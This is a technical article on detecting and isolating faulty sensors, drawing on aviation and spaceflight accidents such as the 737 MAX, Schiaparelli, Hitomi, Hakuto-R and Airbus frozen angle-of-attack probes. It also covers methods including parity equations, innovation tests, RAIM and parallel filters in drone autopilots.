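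Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise and manage a faulty vane. EASA found that the crews did not react as Boeing had assumed and that several simultaneous alerts made it harder for them to identify the cause. The 737 MAX was also supposed to have an alert for disagreement between the two vanes, but an error had made it unavailable in some configurations.

When the MAX returned to service, MCAS could lower the nose only if the two angle-of-attack readings were within 5.5° of each other, according to Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests*. This rule detects a fault without identifying which reading is wrong. That is enough for MCAS because it can stop operating, and EASA's flight tests confirmed that the aircraft remains stable without it.

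### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

Airspeed, altitude and stall warning also depend on the vanes. The aircraft has to isolate the faulty vane when the two disagree, because the pilots can't lose all of these functions each time. EASA asked Boeing to consider adding a third vane, but Boeing decided against it and proposed better monitoring of the existing two. According to FlightGlobal, EASA accepted that the 737's separate computers would make adding a third vane a major engineering task and that no formal rule required one.

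The result is the enhanced angle-of-attack system, which has five software monitors. Boeing has described three of them publicly, without their numerical limits:

- During take-off rotation, when the nose comes up, the vane should turn briefly to a high value. This combines a stuck-value check with the phase of flight, and it would catch a vane that had jammed.
- After take-off, once the aircraft has built up enough speed, the vane should read near zero. A vane with the Lion Air bias would fail this check even if it had moved normally during rotation.
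- After a bird strike, the vane can turn to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. Here the heater current is the related quantity.

The bird-strike monitor can avoid rejecting a true reading by checking the vane heater's current as well as the angle of attack. In a real stall the angle is high, but the heater still draws current. If a bird did hit the vane on the Ethiopian aircraft, a reading of 74.5° and a heater drawing no current would meet the monitor's conditions.

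When a vane fails a check, the software either blocks its data from reaching other systems or replaces the reading with a default value, which limits the error in calculations that need an angle of attack. The pilots also see an "AOA FAIL" message that identifies the left or right vane, so they don't have to work through a long checklist to find out which one failed. If a bad reading gets past the monitors, the pilots can turn off the stick shaker with a new switch.

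The software described in *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* (Broderick, 2023) tracks the two physical vanes. Broderick calls the system a third source of angle-of-attack data, but Boeing's own account describes no independent third measurement that could outvote the vanes. Such a measurement would matter if both vanes failed in a way that the monitors accept.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records of the 737 MAX and its predecessor and say that the new monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This is the manufacturer's own claim, and the search may have missed some failures. Boeing also does not say how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane. In flight tests, Boeing reports, the monitors caught the simulated failures that test pilots inserted.

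The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the first model with the system, on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). This started two legal deadlines for the rest of the MAX family, which FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out as intervals:

- One year after the certification, in October 2027, the FAA may no longer issue an original airworthiness certificate for a 737 MAX whose design lacks the system or an equivalent.
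- Three years after it, in October 2029, nobody may operate a 737 MAX without these changes.

AVweb gives the same two months. According to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, the restrictions apply to US-registered aircraft, and Boeing must pay for the changes. Until the later deadline, pilots may have to switch between aircraft with and without the system. A draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* therefore requires ground training on the differences between the two sets of checklists. The draft says the board did not evaluate switching from an aircraft with the system to one without it.

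### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

An older 737 had already crashed after an automatic function relied on one of two sensors. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at about 1,950 ft when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground by radio echo, began to read −8 ft. The Dutch Safety Board found that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter and reduced the engines to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path. The aircraft lost speed and stalled, and nine people died.

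A range check might have accepted −8 ft, because a radio altimeter can read slightly below zero on the runway. Comparing the two altimeters would have shown a gap of nearly 2,000 ft. The autothrottle would have switched to the right-hand altimeter only if the left-hand one had been flagged as faulty, which it was not.

Checking the height reading against the phase of flight would have helped only if the phase had been determined from other evidence. The autothrottle used the faulty reading of −8 ft to determine that the aircraft was landing, and −8 ft is a reasonable height for a landing aircraft. The barometric altitude would have contradicted the faulty reading.

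### The Schiaparelli lander

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander opened its parachute while descending to Mars. According to the agency's inquiry, the lander then swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the highest rate it could report. The software kept adding up this maximum rate for longer than the real motion justified, and its estimate of the lander's attitude was wrong by about 165°.

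The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly, and the software converted it into a height:

height = radar distance × cos(tilt from vertical)

If the distance is 4 km and the lander hangs upright, the height is 4 km. If the software estimates the tilt at 165°, the cosine is −0.97 and the calculated height is −3.9 km. The lander released its parachute, fired its braking engines for about three seconds and switched them off, as though it had already landed. It then fell from about 3.7 km and was destroyed.

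The inquiry found that the software had no plausibility check on the calculated altitude. A range check would have caught the error, since a lander that is still descending cannot be below the ground. The software would also have needed another height estimate to determine when to brake. It could, for example, have assumed that the lander was hanging roughly upright under its parachute and used the radar distance directly as the altitude.

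## How does a model of the system serve as another sensor?

When an aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, its pitch and climb angles can help show which vane is wrong, because geometry links the three angles. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. A mathematical model uses readings from other kinds of sensors to predict what a sensor should read, and the prediction is used like a reading from an extra duplicate sensor.

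NASA applied the idea to the F-8, a fighter it had converted to digital flight controls. *Dual redundant sensor FDI techniques applied to the NASA F8C DFBW aircraft* (Chow, Willsky and colleagues, 1976) describes a scheme for paired sensors. The difference between two sensors of the same kind shows that one has failed, and relations between different kinds of instruments then identify which one.

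Suppose two gyros measure how fast the nose is rising and read 2.0 and 3.5 degrees per second. Over the same second, the attitude sensor shows the pitch angle going from 4° to 6°. With the wings level, the nose must have risen at 2 degrees per second, so the gyro that reads 3.5 is wrong. *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* (Deckert, 1983) covers the implementation for the F-8's sensors and analyzes flight data.

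Pitch rate and pitch angle are related by geometry alone, so the relationship holds for any aircraft. A model that predicts lift from airspeed and angle of attack also needs aerodynamic data, and an error in those data looks like a sensor fault.

### Parity equations

Potter and Suman put such comparisons into a general form in 1977, according to Nyberg (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*. Let y be the list of all sensor readings and x the list of unknown quantities, such as the vehicle's rotation about each axis. Then

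y = Hx + n + f

H is a table of numbers that describes how each sensor responds to each quantity, n is the noise, and f is the list of sensor faults, which are all zero when the sensors are healthy. The readings can't be checked directly, because x is unknown. The solution is to find a second table, V, for which VH = 0. Multiplying the readings by V gives

Vy = VHx + Vn + Vf = Vn + Vf

Vy does not depend on the unknown x. It stays close to zero while the sensors are healthy, whatever the vehicle does, and moves away from zero when one develops a fault. Each row of V gives one parity equation. The number of independent equations is the number of sensors minus the number of independent unknowns.

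Comparing duplicate sensors is the simplest case. Three airspeed sensors measure one unknown, so there are two parity equations, y₁ − y₂ = 0 and y₂ − y₃ = 0. A fault in sensor 1 violates only the first equation, a fault in sensor 3 violates only the second, and a fault in sensor 2 violates both.

El-Kebir, Ornik and colleagues, in *Robust Detection and Identification of Simultaneous Sensor and Actuator Faults*, give a more interesting arrangement, with six gyros at different angles on a satellite. Each gyro responds to two of the three components of the rotation, ωx, ωy and ωz. With a = 0.707, the healthy readings are:

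- y₁ = a(ωx + ωz) and y₂ = a(ωz − ωx)
- y₃ = a(ωx + ωy) and y₄ = a(ωx − ωy)
- y₅ = a(ωy + ωz) and y₆ = a(ωy − ωz)

Six readings and three unknowns leave three parity equations. One possible set uses four gyros in each:

- r₁ = y₁ − y₂ − y₃ − y₄
- r₂ = y₁ + y₂ − y₅ + y₆
- r₃ = y₃ − y₄ − y₅ − y₆

In r₁, for instance, y₁ − y₂ and y₃ + y₄ both equal 2aωx, so they cancel. If one gyro reads too high, the three residuals respond in a pattern that identifies it:

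| Gyro that reads high | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | 0 |
| 2 | − | + | 0 |
| 3 | − | 0 | + |
| 4 | − | 0 | − |
| 5 | 0 | − | − |
| 6 | 0 | + | − |

If gyro 2 reads 0.2 degrees per second too high, r₁ is −0.2 and r₂ is +0.2, whether the satellite is still or tumbling. When a gyro reads too low, both of its signs reverse, and the resulting pattern still differs from that of any other gyro.

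Once the computer has dropped gyro 2, five gyros remain, with two parity equations, y₁ = y₄ + y₅ and y₁ = y₃ − y₆. These equations would reveal another fault but might not isolate it, because an error in gyro 4 looks the same as an error in gyro 5, and the same is true of gyros 3 and 6.

### Equations that span several readings

Chow and Willsky extended parity equations in 1984 to readings taken at different times. This makes it possible to check a single altimeter against an accelerometer. Suppose a drone records its height once a second. Let h be the height at the first reading, v the climb rate over the first second, and u the change in climb rate by the next second, which the accelerometer supplies. The three heights should be

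- h₀ = h
- h₁ = h + v
- h₂ = h + 2v + u

The residual h₂ − 2h₁ + h₀ − u does not depend on h or v, and it should be zero. If the altimeter jumps by 5 m, the residual is +5 m at that reading, −5 m at the next, and zero after that, even though the altimeter is still wrong. If the altimeter starts to drift by 2 cm per second, the residual is 2 cm for one reading and then returns to zero.

Nyberg calls a fault strongly detectable if it continues to affect a residual while the fault is constant, and distinguishes such faults from those that show up only while they change. He proved that strong detectability depends on the system, not on the choice of residual. No other combination of the same altimeter and accelerometer readings would keep a constant bias visible, so the drone would need another sensor, such as a rangefinder.

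A designer can also make a residual insensitive to a chosen sensor. In the gyro example, r₁ − r₂ = −2y₂ − y₃ − y₄ + y₅ − y₆ doesn't contain y₁, so it stays at zero if only gyro 1 is faulty but responds to a fault in any other gyro. The same technique can remove the effect of an unknown disturbance such as wind. Each removal uses up an equation, so a system with few sensors can remove only a few effects before it has no residuals left to test.

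If a model uses the vehicle's commands to predict its motion, a mismatch between the prediction and a sensor reading can also come from a faulty actuator. El-Kebir and colleagues describe an aircraft whose measured roll rate stays constant. The gyro could be stuck, or an aileron, one of the surfaces that roll the aircraft, could have stopped responding. They write that without redundant sensors, telling these faults apart requires changing the commands and observing the response.

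### The innovation test

In Chow and Willsky, *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, fault detection has two stages: generating a residual and deciding whether it is too large. A Kalman filter already supplies a residual in the form of its innovation. The usual decision rule compares the size of the innovation with the scatter that the filter expects:

test statistic = (z − p)² / S

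Here z is the reading, p is the prediction, and S is the predicted variance of the innovation, which is the prediction's variance P plus the sensor noise's variance R. If the model is right and the errors follow a bell curve, this statistic has a chi-squared distribution and exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time.

Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 100 m, the altimeter reads 103 m, and the variance S of the difference between reading and prediction is 1 m². The test statistic is the squared difference divided by S, or 3²/1 = 9. This is above the threshold of 6.63, so the filter rejects the reading. A healthy altimeter would produce a value this large about once in 370 readings.

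When a sensor delivers several numbers at once, such as a three-dimensional position, the formula also accounts for correlations between their errors. The 99% limit for three numbers is 11.34.

With one reading a second, the 99% limit rejects a healthy reading about every 100 seconds. This does little harm if the filter only skips that reading. PX4 lets users set a separate limit for each type of measurement, in standard deviations. A limit of five standard deviations corresponds to a statistic of 25 and would accept the 103 m reading. ArduPilot's flight logs record equivalent figures as ratios. According to its *EKF2 Estimation System*, a ratio above 1 means the filter is rejecting the sensor, and good sensors typically stay below 0.3 in flight.

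The result depends on S as much as on the reading. If the filter overestimates its accuracy and uses S = 0.25 m², the same 3 m innovation gives a statistic of 36. If it uses S = 4 m², the statistic is 2.25 and the reading passes easily. When vibration makes a drone's height estimate diverge, PX4 recommends doubling the limit for the main height sensor and assuming noisier accelerometers. It warns that these changes make the filter more sensitive to errors in barometric pressure and GPS vertical velocity.

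### Why a slow drift passes

The hovering drone's filter absorbed a slow barometer drift because each innovation was tiny. The size of that innovation follows from the gain. Suppose the barometer's error grows by d between readings. The estimate follows the barometer upwards, and the gap between them stops growing when each correction equals d. Since each correction is K times the innovation,

steady innovation = d / K

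With a gain of 0.2, one reading a second and a barometer drift of 0.02 m/s, the innovation settles at 0.1 m. After ten minutes, the barometer is wrong by 12 m and the estimate is only 8 cm behind it, so the estimate is also wrong by nearly 12 m.

If S is 1 m², a steady innovation of 0.1 m raises the share of readings whose test statistic exceeds the 99% limit from 1% to about 1.04%, too small a change to notice. The steady innovation alone would exceed the limit only if the barometer drifted faster than 0.5 m/s.

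Cumulative tests detect small errors that persist. A healthy filter's innovations scatter evenly around zero, so their sum grows slowly, while a constant shift of 0.1 m adds up. To detect upward drift, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds each innovation to a running total, subtracts a small allowance (here 0.05 m), and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

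The limit again trades false alarms against delay. These figures come from a standard approximation and assume that innovations are independent:

| Alarm limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the drift | Error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 17 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 m |
| 60 m | 25 hours | 17 minutes | 20 m |

The cumulative test can detect a drift that the single-reading test would never detect, but if the false-alarm rate is kept tolerable, it does so only after the estimate is 20 m wrong.

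It also can't show which sensor is responsible. Suppose the barometer is healthy, but the climb rate the filter uses for its predictions is 0.02 m/s too low. Each prediction then falls short by 2 cm, and the innovation again settles at 0.1 m. The sum grows exactly as before, although the height estimate is off by less than 10 cm.

### Running several estimators in parallel

To isolate the fault, a computer can run several estimators, each leaving out a different sensor. The estimator that excludes the faulty sensor remains consistent, and its estimate is unaffected by the fault.

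Suppose a drone at 100 m has three sources of height, namely a barometer, satellite navigation and a rangefinder that points down at flat ground. The barometer has drifted to 112 m. Three estimators each average two of the sources:

| Source left out | Height estimate | Gap between the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer | 100 m | 0 m |
| Satellite navigation | 106 m | 12 m |
| Rangefinder | 106 m | 12 m |

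Only the estimator that excludes the barometer shows no disagreement, so the barometer is probably faulty and the system can use that estimator's altitude of 100 m. The comparison also detects slow drift, as it does with three duplicate sensors.

The method needs more computing power, and it fails if all the estimators use the faulty sensor. It needs even more computing power when two sensors may fail together, because with ten sensors, there are 45 ways to leave out two but only ten ways to leave out one.

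### Satellite receivers

Aviation receivers for satellite navigation (GNSS) use parity checks and parallel solutions in a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver measures how long each satellite's signal takes to arrive, but its clock has an unknown error, so it must solve for four unknowns, three for position and one for the clock.

Four satellites provide four equations, which nearly always have an exact solution. If one satellite's signal makes it seem 500 m too far away, the receiver calculates a wrong position that still fits all four measurements.

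A fifth satellite gives the receiver one parity equation, which it can use to detect a fault. But an error in any of the five satellites violates that equation, so the receiver can't identify which one to exclude. With six satellites, it can leave out each one in turn and test the remaining five. Only the group without the faulty satellite satisfies its parity equation, so the receiver excludes the satellite missing from that group. These minimum numbers are enough only if the satellites are well spread across the sky. A barometric altitude measurement can take the place of one satellite.

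Solution separation is a version of this test that compares positions. The receiver calculates one position from all the satellites, then others with each satellite left out in turn. If a satellite is faulty, its error affects the first position but not the one calculated without it, so the two differ. Noise also causes small differences. If those have a standard deviation of 6 m, the receiver might raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds five times that, or 30 m.

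The same calculation gives a bound on the position error, called the protection level. Suppose satellite 4 is faulty but there is no alarm. The full solution must then lie within 30 m of the solution that omits satellite 4. The error in that second solution comes only from ordinary noise, so if its standard deviation is 8 m, it will very rarely exceed five times that, or 40 m. The full solution is therefore almost certainly within 30 + 40 = 70 m of the true position. The receiver repeats the calculation for every satellite that might be faulty and uses the largest result.

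Each type of flight has an alert limit, the largest position error it can tolerate. A protection level of 70 m is acceptable for a basic instrument approach, which has a horizontal limit of 556 m, but not for an approach with precise vertical guidance, which has a limit of 40 m. The receiver can't support the precise approach even if its actual error is only 2 m, because it might not detect an error above 40 m. The protection level depends on the satellites' positions and the assumed noise, so airlines can predict it before a flight.

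RAIM compares signals received at the same moment, so a slow satellite clock fault can't be absorbed into the estimate as the barometer's drift was. However, its basic form assumes that only one satellite is faulty, and interference that alters all the signals consistently can satisfy every parity equation.

### Switching between filters in drone autopilots

By default, PX4 runs a single Kalman filter and selects sensors before their data reach the filter. According to the PX4 manual, this protects against lost data but not against a sensor that delivers seriously inaccurate data.

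Users with more sensors can run several filters. PX4 creates one for every combination of inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains gyros and accelerometers, and magnetometer, which acts as a compass. Two of each give four filters:

| Filter | IMU | Magnetometer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

If IMU 2 suddenly develops a bias, filters 3 and 4 become inconsistent with their other sensors, while filters 1 and 2 do not. A selector compares the filters and uses the most consistent one. With at least three IMUs, it can also use the median, which isolates a large gyro error faster. PX4's *estimator_selector_status (UORB message)* shows that the selector records accumulated gyro and accelerometer errors as well as test ratios for each filter, so the selection depends partly on errors accumulated over time. PX4 can in theory run 16 filters, and its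 engineers showed during development that a typical autopilot processor could run four with an acceptable load.

This arrangement wouldn't help the hovering drone. PX4 uses only one barometer at a time, even if the drone has several, so all four filters receive the same wrong pressure. PX4 addresses this by comparing the barometer with another kind of sensor. When satellite height is available, the filter uses it to estimate the barometer's bias.

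ArduPilot calls its parallel filters lanes and runs one for each IMU. According to ArduPilot's *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching*, all lanes normally share the same barometer, satellite receiver, airspeed sensor and magnetometer. A setting called affinity lets different lanes use different units of these sensors. Each lane has an error score that takes account of the innovations from all its sensors. ArduPilot accumulates this error relative to the active lane's and switches when another lane has performed better by a set margin. A smaller margin makes it switch more readily, and the manual warns that a bad setting could lead to the loss of the vehicle.

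ArduPilot's developers tested affinity in simulation. When they froze the active lane's airspeed reading, the autopilot switched lanes after the plane accelerated. When they froze the barometer reading, it switched after the plane climbed. It also switched when they added noise of up to 2 m/s to a satellite-navigation velocity reading and when they shifted a magnetometer's reading.

None of these tests involved a slow drift, and PX4 doesn't list slow drift among the faults its selector can isolate, which are sudden changes in IMU bias, saturation and stuck data. Both systems rank filters mainly by how well each agrees with its own sensors. A filter whose estimate has drifted 12 m along with its sensor still has small innovations and can score almost as well as a healthy one. Comparing the height estimates of two lanes with different barometers would reveal the 12 m difference, but not which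 estimate was right.

When a drone has two satellite receivers, the PX4 autopilot uses the preferred one as long as it keeps publishing data and has a three-dimensional position fix. Otherwise, PX4 selects by fix quality and the number of satellites. Neither rule compares the two positions, so a receiver that reports a wrong position with a good fix can remain in use, though the state estimation filter's consistency checks may catch a large error.

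### Hitomi: a satellite that ignored its star tracker

A filter that rejects a reading because of a large innovation treats its prediction as correct. Two spacecraft were lost after their software favored the prediction over a sensor that was working correctly.

Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray observatory that broke up in orbit on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts its cost at $273 million. The satellite measured its rotation with gyros and its attitude with a star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns. A Kalman filter used the star tracker's measurements to estimate the gyros' bias, so that the software could subtract it.

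JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency, reconstructs how the estimate went wrong. Some steps are estimates, because the satellite was out of contact at the time:

1. After Hitomi had turned towards a new target, the software reset the filter with a high gain. The designers had chosen this to make the estimate settle quickly and leave more time for observations. As on earlier occasions, the estimated gyro bias briefly became too large.
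2. Normally, further star tracker data corrected the bias within a short time. On this occasion, the star tracker stopped tracking just after the reset, at about 04:10 Japanese time, and the estimated bias stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour.
3. The satellite was almost still, but after subtracting this bias the software calculated that it was rotating. The control system turned the satellite the other way to stop a rotation that did not exist.
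4. The star tracker was working again by 04:14. By then, its attitude differed from the software's estimate by more than 1°, and the software was set to ignore the star tracker in that case.

At 21.7 degrees per hour, an error of 1° builds up in less than three minutes. The star tracker's attitude readings were correct from then on, but the software never accepted them again because they kept moving further from its own estimate. For nearly six hours the satellite turned at about 22 degrees per hour while its estimated rotation was close to zero. As with the hovering drone, the feedback loop had turned an error in the estimate into real motion.

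JAXA gives three reasons for the 1° rule: the star tracker had occasional bursts of noise, the gyros were accurate enough to bridge a gap, and ground staff could intervene if necessary. The designers had discussed an automatic alarm for when star tracker data had gone unused for too long, but they left the monitoring to the ground staff, who did not receive clear enough instructions.

Hitomi also carried a sun sensor that could have exposed the error. Its accurate field of view covered 20°, but normal observations allowed the sun to be up to 30° off-centre, so using it might have interrupted observations unnecessarily. The designers instead calculated the sun's direction from the attitude estimate, so the check relied on the estimate it was supposed to test. In the last data received, the sun was about 123° from its intended direction.

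The wrong estimate was only one cause of the satellite's destruction. When the wheels that controlled Hitomi's attitude approached their limit, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters and the sun sensor. This might have saved the satellite, but an operator had entered thruster settings with the wrong signs a month earlier, and nobody had verified them. The thrusters made Hitomi spin faster until its solar panels broke off.

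### Hakuto-R: a lander that ignored its altimeter

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R lunar lander on 26 April 2023. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply as the lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater. The reading was correct, because the ground had dropped away. Moon Monday, a lunar exploration newsletter, identifies the crater as Atlas and the sensor as a laser rangefinder.

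The lander's software had not predicted such a change. ispace had included a filter that rejected any altitude too far from the software's own estimate, to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. The software classified the altimeter as faulty and blocked its data from then on.

The lander then completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 m/s. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. The cliff explains about 3 km of this error. ispace does not explain the rest in its announcement, though an estimate would normally drift without an altimeter to correct it.

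The company had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Its many landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. A height test depends on models of both the ground and the lander, and the ground model was wrong by the height of the cliff. A larger limit might have accepted the reading, but it would also have accepted height errors of up to 3 km from real sensor faults. With a map of the terrain, the software could have predicted the jump and kept a tight limit.

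### When to readmit a rejected sensor

The altimeter and the star tracker both kept supplying usable data after the software had rejected them. A rule for reconsidering a rejected sensor after a long disagreement might have corrected either estimate, but it could also readmit a sensor that had failed.

A drone running PX4 can encounter a small version of the Hakuto-R problem when it climbs a slope at a constant height above the ground. Its rangefinder reading stays the same while its accelerometers register a climb, so the filter may reject the rangefinder. After five seconds of disagreement, the filter resets its estimate to match the rangefinder if that is the active source of height. If there are other sources, the filter marks the rangefinder as faulty and continues with the others.

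For satellite navigation, users have to choose between two policies:

| Situation in flight | Automatic mode (the default) | Dead-reckoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong satellite data appear | The estimate can reset to the wrong position | The filter rejects them if the difference is large |
| Correct satellite data return after the estimate has drifted | The estimate resets to the correct position | The filter may label the correct data as faulty |

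The default suits a drone that loses satellite reception only occasionally. Dead-reckoning mode, in which the drone estimates its position from its motion and other sensors, suits one that may face jamming or false signals. As with Hitomi's rule, the risk is that once the estimate has drifted far enough, the system will exclude the sensor that could correct it.

According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)*, planes and ground vehicles guard against a faulty Kalman filter by switching to a simpler attitude algorithm if the filter is not using satellite data even though the receiver has a good fix. Continued rejection of an apparently healthy sensor thus counts as evidence that the filter is wrong.

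None of these rules can protect a drone that receives false satellite data as it starts up. The filter has no earlier estimate to compare the data with, so PX4 can't detect the error. The operator has to notice that the position on the map is wrong, turn off satellite navigation and enter the correct position by hand.

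## Why do redundant sensors sometimes fail together?

Voting among three sensors works as long as no more than one is wrong. A common-cause failure breaks this condition because a single cause, such as ice, interference or a shared design error, disables several channels together. Ice crystals probably disabled the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 in this way, according to the French findings quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Extra channels of the same design give little protection against such causes. If the wrong readings also agree, a voter can reject the one sensor that is still right.

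### The beta-factor model

In the 1970s, Karl Fleming developed a simple way to estimate this risk for nuclear reactors. His beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all channels at once, and the rest are independent.

Let p be the probability that one channel fails during a flight. With three channels, the probability of losing at least two is then approximately

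βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

The first term is the risk from the shared cause. The second applies the earlier calculation for independent failures to the remaining failures. With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the shared term is 5 in 100,000 and the independent term is 0.27 in 100,000, so the shared cause contributes almost twenty times as much risk.

A fourth identical channel reduces only the independent term. These are the chances, per million flights, of losing so many channels that comparison can't pick out a good reading:

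| β | Three channels, at least two fail | Four channels, at least three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 13 | 10 |
| 5% | 53 | 50 |
| 10% | 102 | 100 |

If failures were independent, the fourth channel would reduce the risk by a factor of about 750, but with β = 5% it reduces it by about 5%. Halving β would help far more, lowering the three-channel figure from 53 to 28.

β is hard to estimate from failure records because shared failures are rare. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 instead uses a checklist of questions, such as how well a design separates its channels, and converts the score into a value of β. For sensors, the values range from 1% to 10%, and the table shows that the answer changes almost in proportion to β.

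The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, but in two incidents with Airbus aircraft, ice blocked only two of the three angle-of-attack sensors. The computers were left with two wrong readings that agreed and one correct reading.

### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in France for checks before XL Airways Germany was due to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. It crashed into the Mediterranean about an hour later, killing all seven people on board.

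Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. David and Sartorius (2011), two of the French investigators, explain in *Hands across the sea* that a high-pressure jet can force a little water into a sensor's casing, enough to block the sensor when it freezes. Heaters warm the outer vanes in flight but not the inside of the sensor bodies, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The sensors could also be mounted differently in the manufacturer's qualification tests for water resistance than on a real aircraft.

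Sensors 1 and 2 froze within about two minutes of each other at 32,000 ft, according to extracts from the French report that James Albright reproduces on his pilot training site. Their readings stayed at 4.2° and 3.8° for the rest of the flight. Both values were correct for cruise when the sensors froze. Two healthy sensors in steady flight read nearly the same, so if they freeze at about the same time, their readings stay close.

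The monitoring system gave the crew no warning of the blockage. It is less clear whether the computers also rejected sensor 3, which was working. In the forum thread *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, the anonymous pilot vilas (2015) says they did, but this is weak evidence. Even if they did, it may have made little difference to the protections, because under the rule Airbus later described for the closely related A321, the computers use only sensors 1 and 2 as long as they accept both.

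The crew then tested the protection that is supposed to stop the aircraft from stalling. They reduced power, let the speed fall and waited for the protection to act, but it never did because the computers still received an angle of about 4°.

The cockpit display was also misleading. It shows the speed at which the protection should begin to act and the minimum speed it should allow. The computers calculate these limits from the current airspeed and angle of attack. With the measured angle frozen, the limits were too low and directly proportional to the airspeed, according to Albright's extracts. If a limit were 70% of the airspeed, for example, the display would show 140 knots when the aircraft flew at 200 and 70 knots when it flew at 100. Because the limit fell as the aircraft slowed, the aircraft could never reach it.

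Meanwhile the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser to its full nose-up position. The stall warning, which still responded to sensor 3, sounded at 99 knots and about 2,900 ft. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the airspeed readings diverged as the aircraft rolled and pitched, and the flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers. The system switched to a basic mode without automatic trim. The captain did not move the stabiliser by hand, and the thrust and the stabiliser together pitched the nose up to 57°. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

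Frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The crew had no training for such flights and improvised the test at about 3,000 ft, although the Airbus programme specified 14,000 ft. A pilot who knows the minimum safe speed can stop a failed test without relying on the sensors. The crew's programme listed a minimum of 107 knots for the aircraft's weight, but nobody called it out beforehand.

One check did detect the inconsistency. The aircraft calculates its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. Comparing the two results is a form of analytical redundancy. The frozen sensors made the results differ, and the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight. The crew did not notice the message, which did not mention the angle of attack.

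### Lufthansa flight 1829

Six years later, frozen sensors triggered the same protection when the aircraft did not need it. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's accident investigators, sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° eight minutes after take-off and sensor 2 stuck at 4.6° a minute later. Airbus's analysis gives a frozen value of 4.5°.

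That angle was harmless at the time, but the angle at which the protection starts to act falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. At Mach 0.675 (67.5% of the speed of sound), the limit was 4.2°. The computers' value of 4.5° was above that, so they treated the aircraft as too close to a stall. As soon as the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection became active and lowered the nose.

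As on the 737 MAX, lowering the nose did not change the faulty reading. It made matters worse, because the aircraft gained speed in the dive and the limit fell further below 4.5°. The co-pilot pulled his sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose still dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft descended at 4,000 ft per minute.

The dive also made the healthy sensor, sensor 3, appear faulty. According to BFU, the computers compare each sensor with the average of all three. Suppose the true angle falls to 1.5° while sensors 1 and 2 stay frozen at 4.5°. The average is then 3.5°, so sensor 3 is 2° away from it and the frozen sensors are each only 1° away. Whatever the true angle, sensor 3 is twice as far from the average as each of the other two, so it crosses the rejection threshold first. The computers rejected it about a minute after the dive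 began.

The commander had taken over about 45 seconds into the dive and pulled the stick fully back. With the protection active, the stick's position sets the angle of attack that the computers aim for. At Mach 0.675, full back stick corresponded to 5.8°, above the frozen 4.5°, so the computers raised the nose. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 ft, having lost roughly 4,000 ft, and the commander had to keep pulling to hold it there. At a higher Mach number, this maximum could also have fallen below 4.5°. Airbus later warned operators that even full back stick might not then stop the nose from dropping.

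The crew found no procedure that fitted. A fault message was displayed for sensor 3, and the airline's technicians at first suggested switching off the air data unit connected to it. That changed nothing, because the computers had already rejected sensor 3. The technicians eventually concluded that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, based on the three angles the aircraft had transmitted to the ground. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers no longer had two accepted sources. They switched to a mode without the protection, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely about 50 minutes later. The manufacturer examined the sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that explained the blockage.

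Blocked sensors were a known danger by then. EASA (2012) had published a procedure for crews to keep one air data unit on and switch off the other two if the nose went down uncontrollably, but it covered only aircraft with certain modifications. A month after the Lufthansa incident, EASA extended similar instructions to the whole A320 family. Switching off two units works because it leaves no majority, but the aircraft also loses its stall protection.

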